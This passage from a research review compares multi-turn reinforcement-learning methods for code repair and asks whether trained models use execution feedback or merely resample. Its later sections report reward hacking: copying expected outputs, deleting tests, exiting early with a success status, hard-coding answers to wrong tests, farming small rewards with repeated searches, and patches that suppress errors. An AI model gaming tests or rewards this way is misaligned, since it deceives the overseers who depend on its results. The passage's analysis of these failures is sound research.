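Jain and colleagues compared μCode with Multi-STaR, which collects the untrained model's episodes that end in a correct program and trains the model to imitate them. Multi-STaR is a crude end-of-episode rule because the final result decides whether the whole episode is used for training, but it involves no reinforcement learning. Both methods used the 374 training problems in MBPP. At test time, each model wrote one program per turn for up to three turns.

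| Method | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| μCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

μCode beat Multi-STaR in three of the four columns. In the fourth, HumanEval with the 8B model, it lost by 1.9 points and did worse than the untrained model. HumanEval has 164 problems, so this loss is about three problems, as is μCode's lead with the 1B model. The 4.6-point lead on MBPP with the 8B model is the most convincing result in the table, at about 23 of 500 problems.

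Even that lead shrank to 0.2 points (68.8% for μCode, 68.6% for Multi-STaR) when the models wrote five programs per turn and the system chose among them with the public tests and a verifier. On HumanEval, the 8B version of μCode still trailed, by 62.2% to 63.2%, while the 1B version still led by 2.8 points on MBPP and 2.1 on HumanEval. Jain and colleagues conclude that μCode beats methods that rely on the actual test results "by a large margin", but their 8B results don't support this.

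The methods compared also differ in more than their credit rule. Multi-STaR had neither μCode's learned verifier for choosing training targets nor its second cycle of training. Jain and colleagues report no measure of spread for these scores.

### What the training cost

The only training times measured on the same hardware are for MURPHY and ReVeal. With Qwen3-4B and eight H100 GPUs, MURPHY took about 11 hours and ReVeal about 23, or roughly 90 and 180 GPU-hours. *MURPHY* says ReVeal takes longer because it trains the model to check its own code, and gives the longer training time as the reason for including ReVeal in only one experiment. There is no matching figure for GRPO-MT, so the effect of MURPHY's credit rule on training time is unknown.

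These runs used far less compute than RLEF's, which took about 5,800 GPU-hours for an 8B model. Much of that gap is due to the amount of training. One pass through MURPHY's 1,000 problems produces at most 72,000 programs, whereas RLEF trained on about 3 million episodes.

Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that COBALT takes 16.9 seconds per training example on four GPUs, compared with 26.7 seconds for VeRPO on eight, or about a third of the GPU time. They worked out VeRPO's figure from a published chart. The COBALT figure leaves out the time spent collecting the histories beforehand, so the real saving is smaller by an unknown amount.

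### No direct comparison with RLEF

None of these experiments includes RLEF. *MURPHY* leaves it out because RLEF needs a lot of compute and a separate value function.

GRPO-MT is a poor stand-in for RLEF. Both give a single reward at the end of the episode, but GRPO-MT lacks RLEF's separate baseline for each turn. Some of MURPHY's lead over GRPO-MT may therefore come from better baselines, which RLEF already has in another form.

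The final-reward version of ReVeal is closer to RLEF because it also uses PPO with a value function. Adding turn-level rewards raised its scores by 1.6 and 3.0 points, less than most of MURPHY's leads over GRPO-MT. The gains may be smaller because a value function already provides some of the benefit of turn-level credit, but the models, training problems and benchmarks differ too much to establish this.

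ReVeal's comparison is also the only one of these that uses a model above 8 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for larger models, and Chen and colleagues do not test other sizes.

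## Do trained models use the feedback or simply draw another sample?

A model can solve more problems in three turns than in one without learning anything from the error messages, because extra tries raise the chance of success even when they are independent. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it within three tries is $1-(1-0.3)^3$, or about 66%.

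A model can succeed on a later attempt in two ways. In *repair*, it changes the program based on the content of the execution feedback. In *resampling*, it writes a new program that would have been as good without that content. If a model only resamples, a user can get the same benefit with less compute by drawing several programs at once from the original prompt. Giving a failed attempt credit for being informative also makes sense only if later attempts use the information.

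*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows that a score over several turns can mislead, because extra attempts raise it even without feedback. Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of MBPP+ problems with its first program. With up to eight retries in which it saw its failed program and the test output, it reached 68.8%, a gain of 12.2 points. It reached 74.9% with eight retries from the original prompt and no mention of the failure.

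### Four ways to tell repair from resampling

The simplest test compares repair over several turns with the same number of independent attempts, such as three of each. If repair solves more problems, something in the history helped, but not necessarily the error message. Seeing its own failed program might be enough to make the model try another approach. If repair solves fewer, the error message may still have helped, but less than seeing the failed program hurt.

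Suppose a model has just failed a problem. Let $q_{\text{fresh}}$ be its chance of success from the original prompt, $q_{\text{notice}}$ its chance when the prompt adds the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong, and $q_{\text{feedback}}$ its chance when the real test output replaces the notice. Then

$$q_{\text{feedback}} - q_{\text{fresh}} = (q_{\text{notice}} - q_{\text{fresh}}) + (q_{\text{feedback}} - q_{\text{notice}}).$$

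The equal-budget test measures the left side. Only the last term measures the value of the message's content.

A second test replaces the feedback with a message about another problem. The prompt keeps its usual form, so a drop in the score shows that the model's next program depended on the feedback's content. But the drop can overstate the value of the real message, because a model that writes code to pass another problem's tests may do worse than one that gets no details.

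Withholding the feedback messages avoids that danger. Withholding them at test time shows how much a trained model relies on them, although a model trained with them may also do worse simply because the prompt is unfamiliar. Withholding them during training shows what training with them adds, if nothing else changes, including the rule that ends an episode.

Researchers can also look at the edits. A model that returns the same program has not repaired it. A small change at the line named in a stack trace suggests repair. A completely different program suggests resampling, though it can also be a repair, since the right response to a timeout is often a new algorithm. An edit's location is better evidence than its size, but the measurements described below cover only size.

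### Untrained models often do better with a fresh start

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues made it standard to compare repair with independent sampling at equal budgets. On APPS, a set of Python problems ranging from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 with repair beat independent sampling by at most 8%. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. For every model they tested, repair became more worthwhile as the number of initial programs grew.

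They suggest that one reason repair had so little advantage is that models repair their programs more successfully on easy problems, where a fresh attempt is also more likely to succeed. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that plain repeated calls did about as well as elaborate debugging systems.

Better feedback helped these models. When Olausson and colleagues gave Code Llama explanations written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and gave GPT-3.5 explanations written by GPT-4, repair beat independent sampling at every budget. So the models could use a good explanation even though they couldn't write one. But the explanations may also have revealed part of the solution, which a list of failed tests doesn't do.

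Verma measured the terms of the formula separately, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with no extra training in repair. All retries used the same random sampling, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The table shows the percentage of the 378 MBPP+ problems solved within eight retries.

| What the retry prompt adds | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
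| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower when shown the failed program. Replacing the bare notice with real test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The 2.6 points amount to about ten problems, so the content of the test output may still help slightly.

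Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*, a tendency to stay close to a program already in the prompt. When the models saw their failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. Adding solved examples of other problems to the prompt made no measurable difference, so the extra length probably did not cause the loss. The loss also appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where it was 13.8 points for the 1.3B version, whose first programs were usually wrong, and 4.5 points for the 6.7B version. Anchoring apparently does less damage when the first attempt is better.

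These results concern short problems and small models, but they suggest that training could raise a model's multi-turn score by several points merely by stopping it from repeating itself, even if it makes no use of the test output.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to five attempts with feedback against five independent samples on HumanEval. Larger models seemed to do better at repair. Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of problems with repair and 79.9% with independent samples. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with independent samples, Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% and 86.0%, and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way.

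This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, though, because the repair runs always chose the most probable token while the independent samples used random sampling. The 70B model's lead is four problems, and its first-attempt score varied from 81.1% to 84.1% between sessions in another experiment. The same tests also produced the feedback and decided the score, so a program could score well by fitting those particular cases.

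Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, whereas Verma found that fresh attempts used the fewest at every model size. The results probably differ because only the repair runs in the HumanEval comparison stopped at the first success. The 70B model's repair runs took 236 attempts and 112,000 tokens in total. 236 fresh attempts would have used about 66,000 tokens if each had used as many as the average independent sample.

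The type of error seemed to matter. Across the seven models in the study, repair eventually fixed about 77% of name errors (references to something undefined) on HumanEval, but only about 45% of wrong outputs. Seeing the name of the undefined variable presumably helps a model more than seeing that a test failed. But name errors may also be easier to avoid on a fresh attempt, and there is no comparison of repair with fresh attempts by error type.

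Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, might make better use of a feedback message. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from repair on HumanEval, rising from 73.2% to 90.2%. Arimbur attributes its low starting score partly to reasoning text that interfered with extracting the code, so some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers. The comparison with independent samples didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3 ran with its reasoning mode off.

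### RLEF at an equal budget

Before training, the Llama models in the RLEF experiments tended to repeat themselves, much like the small models in the anchoring study. Gehring and colleagues compared three independent programs with three turns, before and after training, and counted only one selected program towards the score in both cases. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with independent programs first and turns second.

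| Model | CodeContests test | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 11.8 / 10.5 | 65.3 / 63.9 | 58.3 / 60.5 |
| 8B, RLEF | 9.7 / 16.0 | 67.5 / 69.5 | 57.0 / 63.1 |
| 70B, untrained | 26.2 / 27.4 | 73.2 / 75.0 | 66.9 / 70.2 |
| 70B, RLEF | 30.3 / 40.1 | 78.6 / 80.4 | 67.6 / 72.2 |

Before training, the 70B model scored 1.2 points higher on CodeContests when it worked over several turns than when it wrote independent programs. After training, it scored 9.8 points higher. The 8B model went from scoring 1.3 points lower over several turns to scoring 6.3 points higher. Its score from independent programs fell, so it improved on this test set only when it worked over several turns.

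The other benchmarks give weaker support. On HumanEval+, the 70B model improved by 5.4 points in both formats, so its advantage from turns stayed at 1.8 points. It evidently learned to write better programs, but it showed no sign of getting better at using feedback on that benchmark. On MBPP+, its advantage from turns grew from 3.3 to 4.6 points. The 8B model's advantage grew by more than three points on each benchmark.

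The CodeContests validation problems complicate the result for the 8B model. After RLEF, it solved 16.2% of them with independent programs and 17.2% over three turns, compared with 9.4% and 8.9% before training. Most of its gain on this set therefore remained without feedback. Gehring and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between the two sets. With 117 validation problems, a gap of a few points can come from a handful of problems, but the rise in the independent score amounts to about eight problems. The 70B model's results don't conflict in this way. On validation, it solved 25.8% with independent programs, about the same as before training, and 37.5% over three turns.

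The low sampling temperature probably inflates the advantage of additional turns over independent samples somewhat. All the scores in the table come from a temperature of 0.2, where a model rarely strays from its most probable output, so independent samples tend to resemble each other. A new turn changes the prompt and can lead the model to write a different program. Reinforcement learning may add to the problem by narrowing the range of programs a model writes.

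Training without feedback can widen the gap in the equal-budget test. The 70B model trained on single attempts solved 27.3% of the test set with independent programs and 32.9% over three turns, a gap of 5.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model in the same experiment. The model may have become better at applying an ability to use feedback that it already had, or its independent programs may have become too similar. Either way, RLEF's 9.8-point gap can't all be due to training on error messages.

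In a second experiment, Gehring and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which makes independent programs more varied. They divided a fixed budget of programs among episodes of different lengths and let the system submit ten programs. Before training, the 8B model usually did best with independent programs. The 70B model did better with three or five turns, although independent programs were competitive at small budgets. After RLEF, episodes of three, five or ten turns beat independent programs for both models, and five turns worked best. The low temperature alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage, which also extends beyond the three turns used in training. Ten turns did no better than five because longer episodes leave fewer fresh starts within the same budget.

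### Feedback from the wrong problem

The equal-budget scores still don't show which part of the history helps. Gehring and colleagues tested whether it is the feedback message by giving the trained models feedback from unrelated problems.

For each problem, the researchers picked another problem from the same set, ran one of its known incorrect programs on its public tests, and showed the model the result. The original problem's public tests still decided when the episode ended, so the model got another turn after every failure and stopped as soon as its program passed. A model that ignored the messages would therefore have kept its score.

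The most direct evidence that RLEF-trained models use the content of the feedback comes from giving them false feedback. The models then repaired far fewer errors. Pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single episode, also fell, and it fell further as the turn limit rose. With real feedback, the chance of a correct final program kept increasing with more turns.

The drop was much smaller for pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten final programs is correct. Gehring and colleagues infer that, without useful feedback, the models resort to trying a series of different programs. Such a model could still find a correct program in at least one of ten episodes, but each episode would be less likely to succeed.

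However, part of this contrast is arithmetic. Suppose false feedback lowers pass@1 on a problem from 40% to 25%. Pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten independent episodes, then falls only from 99.4% to 94.4%, whether the model is making varied attempts or weaker repairs. The small drop in pass@10 is consistent with resampling but doesn't prove it.

The models' edits are better evidence that training makes successive programs more varied than that it teaches models to use the feedback. Gehring and colleagues ran 20 episodes on each of the 282 validation and test problems and measured the similarity of successive programs with chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. The trained models made larger changes than the untrained ones. The untrained models often repeated a failed program, so almost any substantial change would have improved their chances, even without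 feedback.

The trained models' first programs also produced fewer wrong outputs but more timeouts. One possible reason is that RLEF's reward doesn't penalize a slow first program if a later turn fixes it. In later turns, the models recovered from every type of error more often than before training.

The experiments support both better repair and more varied sampling. After RLEF, models made larger edits between attempts, so their attempts were more varied. They did worse when given false feedback, so the variation also depended on the message. Gehring and colleagues similarly credit a major part of the improvement to better first programs and greater diversity. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from repair and how much from sampling. The drop under false feedback doesn't measure how much repair adds, because false feedback can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information.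 Telling the model only "your program failed" at test time, with the same stopping rule, would give a better estimate.

### Training with only "try again"

In one training run, Gehring and colleagues removed the test results from the messages to the 8B model, so that each new turn began with "Give it another try." The resulting model solved 12.2% of validation problems and 10.9% of test problems, compared with 17.2% and 16.0% for ordinary RLEF.

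Training on three turns without test results gave 10.9% on the test set, the same as training on single attempts. On the validation set, it scored two points higher than single-attempt training. Training a model to write a second and third program therefore seems to add little unless the model receives new information between turns.

But the run also removed early stopping. The model always had to write three programs, even if the first passed the public tests, and the reward depended on the last one. A model without feedback had no test results to indicate whether it should keep its program or replace it.

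Losing early stopping could by itself lower the solve rate substantially. A model that ignores all messages and has an independent 10% chance of writing a correct program at each turn would solve 10% of problems if only the third program counted, but 27% if a perfect test ended the episode at the first correct program. The actual benefit would be smaller, because real attempts on one problem are less independent and public tests are less reliable, but early stopping could still account for much of the roughly five-point difference between the two RLEF runs.

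Training without test results between turns also gives the model little incentive to make its second program different from its first. The SCoRe paper similarly found that models without feedback learned not to change their answers. Gehring and colleagues add to the uncertainty by not specifying whether the trained model got feedback or early stopping when they tested it. Using the public tests only to decide when to stop, without showing the model their messages, would have isolated the value of those messages.

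Adding results from hidden tests helped the 70B model on the test problems, but the cause is similarly unclear. The larger set of tests supplied more detail, but it presumably also stopped fewer episodes on a wrong program, and either change could explain the gain.

### μCode's gains from turn to turn

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy after each turn for their 1B models. μCode kept improving with each turn on MBPP and HumanEval, while the untrained model and Multi-STaR improved only marginally. The researchers take this as evidence that μCode's generator makes better use of execution feedback.

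The measurement can't show whether the model uses the feedback. It counts a problem as solved at turn $t$ if the system had solved it at any turn up to $t$, so the score can't fall. The system also chose among five candidates at every turn. With that many chances, its score could rise steadily through resampling alone.

The competing models also had several candidates per turn, so the extra samples alone don't explain why μCode improved faster. But each generator had its own verifier, and a verifier that picks better candidates would raise the scores at every turn even if the generator made no use of the feedback. The generator may also have learned to write more varied candidates, which would give the verifier a wider range to select from.

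Without this selection, training improved the larger model's final scores only slightly. When the system picked one of the five candidates at random, the 8B version of μCode solved 60.5% of MBPP and 59.1% of HumanEval, 1.2 points more than the untrained model on each. Training raised the 1B version's scores from 34.4% to 37.9% on MBPP and from 23.0% to 31.5% on HumanEval. Jain and colleagues don't report these scores by turn, so the gains could come from a better first program rather than better use of the feedback.

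μCode's training method gives no strong reason to expect repair, because the model is trained to produce the same target program for every history of a problem, regardless of the feedback. In the μCode paper's worked example, the program chosen at the second turn takes a new approach, while two lower-ranked candidates resemble programs from the first turn. The new approach may well have been the right choice, but the verifier was not given the feedback, so it could not assess whether a candidate responded to it.

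### MURPHY's first and third programs

*MURPHY* reports scores for the first program and after three turns without selecting among candidates, which makes it easier to see where the gains arise. The method's lead over GRPO-MT didn't always grow between those two points. The untrained models' scores can be compared at the same points. The table shows each model's improvement from the first program to the third turn in percentage points. It also shows the improvement as a share of the problems the first program failed, because a model with a better first program has fewer failures left to fix.

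| Model and benchmark | Untrained: points gained | MURPHY: points gained | Untrained: share of failures | MURPHY: share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 8.8 | 6.7 | 14% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 9.7 | 10.3 | 12% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 5.9 | 6.9 | 23% | 34% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 10.5 | 17.3 | 19% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 3.5 | 3.3 | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 18.8 | 20.0 | 39% | 43% |

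MURPHY's lead over the untrained model grew substantially only with Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP, from 1.3 points on the first program to 8.1 after three turns. With OLMo on HumanEval, the lead shrank from 8.3 points on the first program to 6.2.

The shares of failures recovered are more favorable to repair. MURPHY's share was larger in five of the six rows, even though the problems left over after a better first program are probably harder. But a model that makes more varied second and third attempts would also recover more failures. *MURPHY* has no run with an equal number of independent programs, and it doesn't swap or withhold the feedback, so its results can't separate the two explanations. The reflection that the model writes before each retry is another complication, because in the anchoring study a written diagnosis reduced repetition even in models with no training in repair.

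The LiveCodeBench results are similarly mixed. *MURPHY* cites its growing lead over the other methods on medium problems as a sign that the benefits of training compound over successive corrections. But its lead over the untrained Qwen3-4B on those problems was 5.8 points on the first program, 7.9 after three turns and 5.9 after five. On hard problems, that lead grew from 3.6 points to 5.1 after five turns, which could reflect either better repair or more variety among the five attempts.

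## What can go wrong when test results guide and reward each turn?

Models trained with RLEF respond to the content of error messages, so a wrong test can mislead them. Rewards can also cause problems, because some ways of adding up scores give a higher total reward to a slow repair than to a correct first program.

### Copying the answers

Hidden tests guard against programs that print expected outputs copied from an error message. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists this trick among the known ways to earn test rewards dishonestly. It also lists deleting or changing the tests and exiting early with a success status, which an agent can do when it works on a whole repository.

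Hidden tests don't help if the agent can find the whole solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that searched issue discussions and pull requests for the published fix and built their patches from it. Such a patch can pass every hidden test. The developers added training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning and revises the turn, and they report that this improved its behavior.

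In RLEF, the model gets no further turn to fix a wrong program that happens to pass the public tests. Chen and colleagues instead tell the model that its program passed and ask it to check the program against cases it hasn't seen. They didn't measure what this request adds.

### Wrong tests and correct programs

Public tests may be wrong, especially if a model generated them. To see how models respond, Chen and colleagues took the problems in TACO-Dev, picked two public tests for each and swapped their expected outputs. They dropped problems whose public tests all had the same output, which left 184. Each problem had four public tests, so two were now wrong and two were still right, while the hidden tests stayed correct. The model could revise its program up to eight times, each time after seeing one public test it had failed.

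A correct program fails both swapped tests and passes the other two, so the model receives a false error message every time it writes a correct program. It can keep that program only by ignoring the message, up to eight times in a row. Chen and colleagues call changing a program to satisfy a wrong test *in-context reward hacking*, because the behavior arises during the episode without any change to the model's weights.

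They tested six models. The COBALT versions in the table had single-turn training first. The middle columns give the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions | Correct programs spoiled by the first revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 | at least 16% |
| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT | 40.3 | 37.9 | 35.3 | at least 6% |
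| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | at least 11% |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 | at least 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 | at least 12% |
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | at least 13% |

Chen and colleagues don't directly report how often models abandoned correct programs, but their scores imply a minimum. Claude's score fell 8.4 points from 68.9 on the first revision, so at least 12% of its correct programs became wrong. The share is higher if the revision also fixed some wrong programs.

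After that, GPT-5's score alternately fell and rose from turn to turn, because it often changed a program to satisfy a wrong test and then changed it back when a correct test failed. Claude's errors accumulated, whereas its score had kept improving over the turns on the original problems, which had correct tests.

COBALT training appears to make models more vulnerable to false feedback than the single-turn training that came before it. Over eight revisions with false feedback, the R1-Distill model with only single-turn training fell from 36.3% to 35.3%, while the COBALT version started four points higher and fell to the same 35.3%. For Qwen3, COBALT's lead over single-turn training shrank from 3.6 points to 0.8. Compared with the original models, COBALT's Qwen3 lost more points, but its R1-Distill lost slightly fewer.

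### Three ways to satisfy a wrong test

Chen and colleagues also counted individual hacks, which they defined as revisions where the previous program failed the wrong test in the message and the new program passed both that test and all the correct public tests. They sorted 50 examples by hand into three kinds, then had GPT-5 classify the rest. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 47 of the 50.

*Hard coding* means adding a special case for the input in the feedback message. In one problem, the program had to check whether a number is prime, and the swapped tests expected False for 2 and True for 0. A model first rewrote its program to return False for 2. After receiving the test for 0, it added a line that returned True for that input.

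In *logic overfitting*, the model adds a rule that looks general but exists only to satisfy the incorrect test. After one program received a malformed input, the model added a step that shifted all the numbers so that the smallest became 1. The step does nothing on valid inputs, where the smallest number is already 1, so some of the counted hacks are harmless.

In *semantic drifting*, the program ends up solving a different problem. One task asks for the least a shopper must pay if he can steal items while the cashier is busy with other items. A wrong test gave 0 as the answer for a case where he had no time to steal anything. The model's new program let him skip the checkout, so it printed 0 for every input.

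Semantic drifting made up 40–70% of the hacks for most models. Hard coding accounted for 435 of the 855 hacks by the COBALT version of Qwen3, although Chen and colleagues call it relatively rare. The original Qwen3 had 229 hacks in total. For R1-Distill, the total rose from 61 to 196. Part of this rise may reflect greater skill, since a revision counts as a hack only if the program also passes the correct public tests.

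### Practice with false messages

COBALT trains on stored histories, so it is easy to add false feedback without generating new programs. Chen and colleagues swapped expected outputs in 4,327 training problems, ran the last program in each stored history on the altered tests, and replaced the real message with the false one. This added about 6,400 examples for R1-Distill and 6,900 for Qwen3, increasing the original training sets by roughly half.

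Hacks fell from 855 to 85 for Qwen3 and from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill. Under false feedback, Qwen3's score now rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions. R1-Distill's score rose from 42.5% to 44.1% on the first revision but dropped to 40.3% by the eighth. Its training histories covered at most three turns, which may be why its score fell in later revisions.

The model may learn to distrust all feedback. To check for this, Chen and colleagues used the Qwen3 versions to measure how often the next program passed the test in the message. A problem counts as "solvable" if at least a quarter of its sampled episodes contained a correct program.

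| Problems and training | Correct test | Wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, ordinary COBALT | 65.3% | 15.4% |
| All problems, with false feedback added | 51.5% | 2.1% |
| Solvable problems, ordinary COBALT | 74.8% | 13.5% |
| Solvable problems, with false feedback added | 74.4% | 1.6% |

On problems the model could solve, it rejected wrong tests and continued to satisfy correct ones. The loss came from harder problems. Chen and colleagues read 50 episodes in which the model failed to satisfy a correct test, and found that it had usually tried to satisfy the test but made the wrong edit. In nine episodes it also questioned the test, with remarks such as "Maybe the feedback is wrong".

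With ordinary feedback, the added examples raised three of the four final scores on TACO-Dev and LiveCodeBench by one to two points. Qwen3's LiveCodeBench score fell by half a point, or about one problem. Chen and colleagues see a trade-off between robustness and performance on unfamiliar problems, but the drop in satisfying correct tests supports this better than the half-point drop does.

The remedy is promising, but the false tests in training and evaluation came from the same swapping procedure, so a model could learn to spot outputs that belong to another test. A wrong test based on a plausible misreading of the problem might be harder to reject. Semantic drifting also persisted, accounting for 64 of Qwen3's 85 remaining hacks.

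### Rewards that pay for delay

Suppose success ends an episode and the reward for each program is the share of tests it passes. If the first program is correct, the total reward is 1.0. If the model instead writes three programs that score 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the total is 2.8, so it gets almost three times the reward for taking longer.

Discounting later rewards reduces this incentive but may not remove it. With a discount of 0.4, the three programs return 0.9 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.42, still more than 1.0. For a single near miss with score $p$, followed by a certain success, the return is

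$$p + \gamma, \quad \text{which exceeds 1 whenever } p > 1-\gamma.$$

At a discount of 0.4, any near miss that passes more than 60% of the tests is worth more than an immediate solution. In a group that contains both, the correct first program gets a lower advantage than the near miss.

Rewarding changes in score solves the problem. The three programs then receive rewards of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 1.0, and any discount makes delayed success worth slightly less than immediate success. Another solution is to give partial credit only when the episode fails, so that a near miss on the way to success would earn nothing extra. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this sort of partial credit, rewarding a failed attempt for the tests it passes so that the model can still learn from it.

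These incentives follow from the arithmetic, but models don't necessarily learn to exploit them. The closest observation is that early COBALT models tended to keep writing partially correct programs, but COBALT rewards each program separately, so those models weren't collecting a sum of rewards. They may have kept writing such programs because partial credit was easier to get. Chen and colleagues give no figures for the effect of switching to a stepped reward.

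Kevin's discounted sum of rewards also led to weaker first kernels. But there a wrong kernel scores 0 and the episode continues after the first correct one. Failing on the first turn therefore lowers the total reward, so the weaker first kernels probably have another cause.

### Bonuses for failing first

SCoRe's large progress bonus can favor a poor first attempt, and a much smaller bonus can too. Let two attempts earn their own scores plus twice the improvement between them:

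$$r_1 + r_2 + 2(r_2 - r_1).$$

Failing and then succeeding earns a total reward of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while succeeding twice earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the algorithm credits the first attempt with this total, it will reinforce deliberate failure. If the second attempt has more than a two-thirds chance of success, failing first earns more on average than succeeding twice. With SCoRe's multiplier of ten, the break-even chance is only 18%.

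If the first attempt also gets a bonus for its progress from zero, succeeding twice gives a total reward of 4, while failing and then succeeding still gives 3, so the incentive to fail first disappears. Alternatively, training can give the bonus only to the second attempt and leave it out of the first attempt's return. COBALT does this by design, since the earlier programs come from stored histories.

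*Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) used a related reward for a model that repairs code through editing commands. A command earns 1.0 if it solves a task that was unsolved one turn earlier. This reward performed best of the three task rewards in the experiments. But if an algorithm added these rewards over an episode that continued after success, a model could solve the task, break the program and solve it again, earning 2.0 in total. Subtracting 1.0 for breaking a correct program would prevent that.

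Experiments have shown a model exploiting an earlier turn to increase a later reward. In *MONA* (2025), a model writes tests, then writes code and is rewarded for the share of those tests the code passes, so the easiest way to score well is to write easy tests. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the test-writing step with the later reward, learned a two-step strategy that exploited this. A model trained with MONA's method, which optimizes each step without that later reward, did not learn the strategy. ReVeal addresses the same risk by checking the model's tests against a known correct solution.

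### Gated Reward Accumulation

When small rewards are easy to earn and the main goal is very hard, a model may stop pursuing the goal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, observed this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that repaired software repositories. The model could issue at most 15 tool commands per task, and a step here is one command rather than a complete program.

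The main reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. Regardless of test results, each command could earn another 0.4 for correct formatting, a tool call that ran, and the choice of tool. If these rewards are simply added to the main one and every command earns the full 0.4, a model that submits a failing patch after five commands gets 2.0, while one that uses all 15 commands and never submits gets −2 + 6 = 4.0.

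When trained with direct addition, the model predictably ran the same text search over and over until it reached the limit. Its total reward rose throughout training while the main reward fell.

Gated Reward Accumulation counts the small rewards only if the main reward reaches a threshold. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that a model that submits nothing, or an empty patch, gets none of the small rewards. Their formula would also withhold these rewards from a model whose patch fails the tests, but their description and comparison of thresholds imply that such a model keeps them. The table gives results as percentages of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

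| Training | Submitted | Submitted with a change to the code | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Direct addition, 100 updates | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 75 updates | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 100 updates | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the model got no better at repairing code. Most of the extra submissions were empty. After 75 updates, 71% of attempts ended with an empty patch, up from 28% before training. The main reward encourages this, since an empty patch scores one point higher than not submitting. On kBench-50, a set of Linux kernel crashes, submissions rose from 22% to 86% and non-empty submissions from 12% to 42%, but the model solved none of the tasks.

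With no effective gate, submissions fell to zero after 75 updates. The model improved more slowly when the gate required a working patch than when it required only a submission, which suggests that the small rewards helped the model learn to finish.

Gating also leaves the incentive to delay. A correct patch earns a reward of 12 after five commands and 16 after fifteen. With gating, the programs that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 would receive the full 2.8 because the last one succeeded.

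### When the check or the computer fails

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix C and C++ code that wouldn't compile. They had no tests to run, and a patch can compile without correctly repairing the code, for example by commenting out the line that caused the error. When the model was rewarded only for patches that compiled, the share of patches that compiled rose early and then fell, while the share of correct repairs stagnated.

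Their remedy gives a reward of 0.5 if the patch compiles and another 0.5 if a second language model judges it equivalent to a known repair. Over a longer run, the share of 400 evaluation tasks that this judge rated as correctly repaired rose from 38.5% to 48.0%. The judge can also accept bad patches. In an audit of 200 patches it had accepted, human reviewers rejected 24, including 11 that merely suppressed the error message.

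Even an accurate test gives a false result if the computer running it fails. A container may not start, or a compiler may run out of memory because other jobs are using too much. If the attempt then scores 0, as a bad repair would, training makes the model's actions in that attempt less likely.

Li and colleagues gave model inference, file operations and compilation separate limits, so that a queue for one wouldn't cause timeouts in another. They also sorted failed attempts by cause. After an infrastructure fault, the algorithm ignores everything the model wrote in that attempt. If the model repeats itself endlessly, the algorithm penalizes only the last step. It counts ordinary failed repairs in full.

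This leaves some noise, because an ignored attempt still enters GRPO's group average as a 0. Suppose six of eight patches compile but don't repair the error, and the other two attempts hit a fault. The six patches each score 0.5, and the group average is 0.375. Each wrong patch therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58, although all six are equally wrong and the model should learn nothing from comparing them. Removing the two attempts that hit a fault from the average would fix this, but groups would then vary in size.

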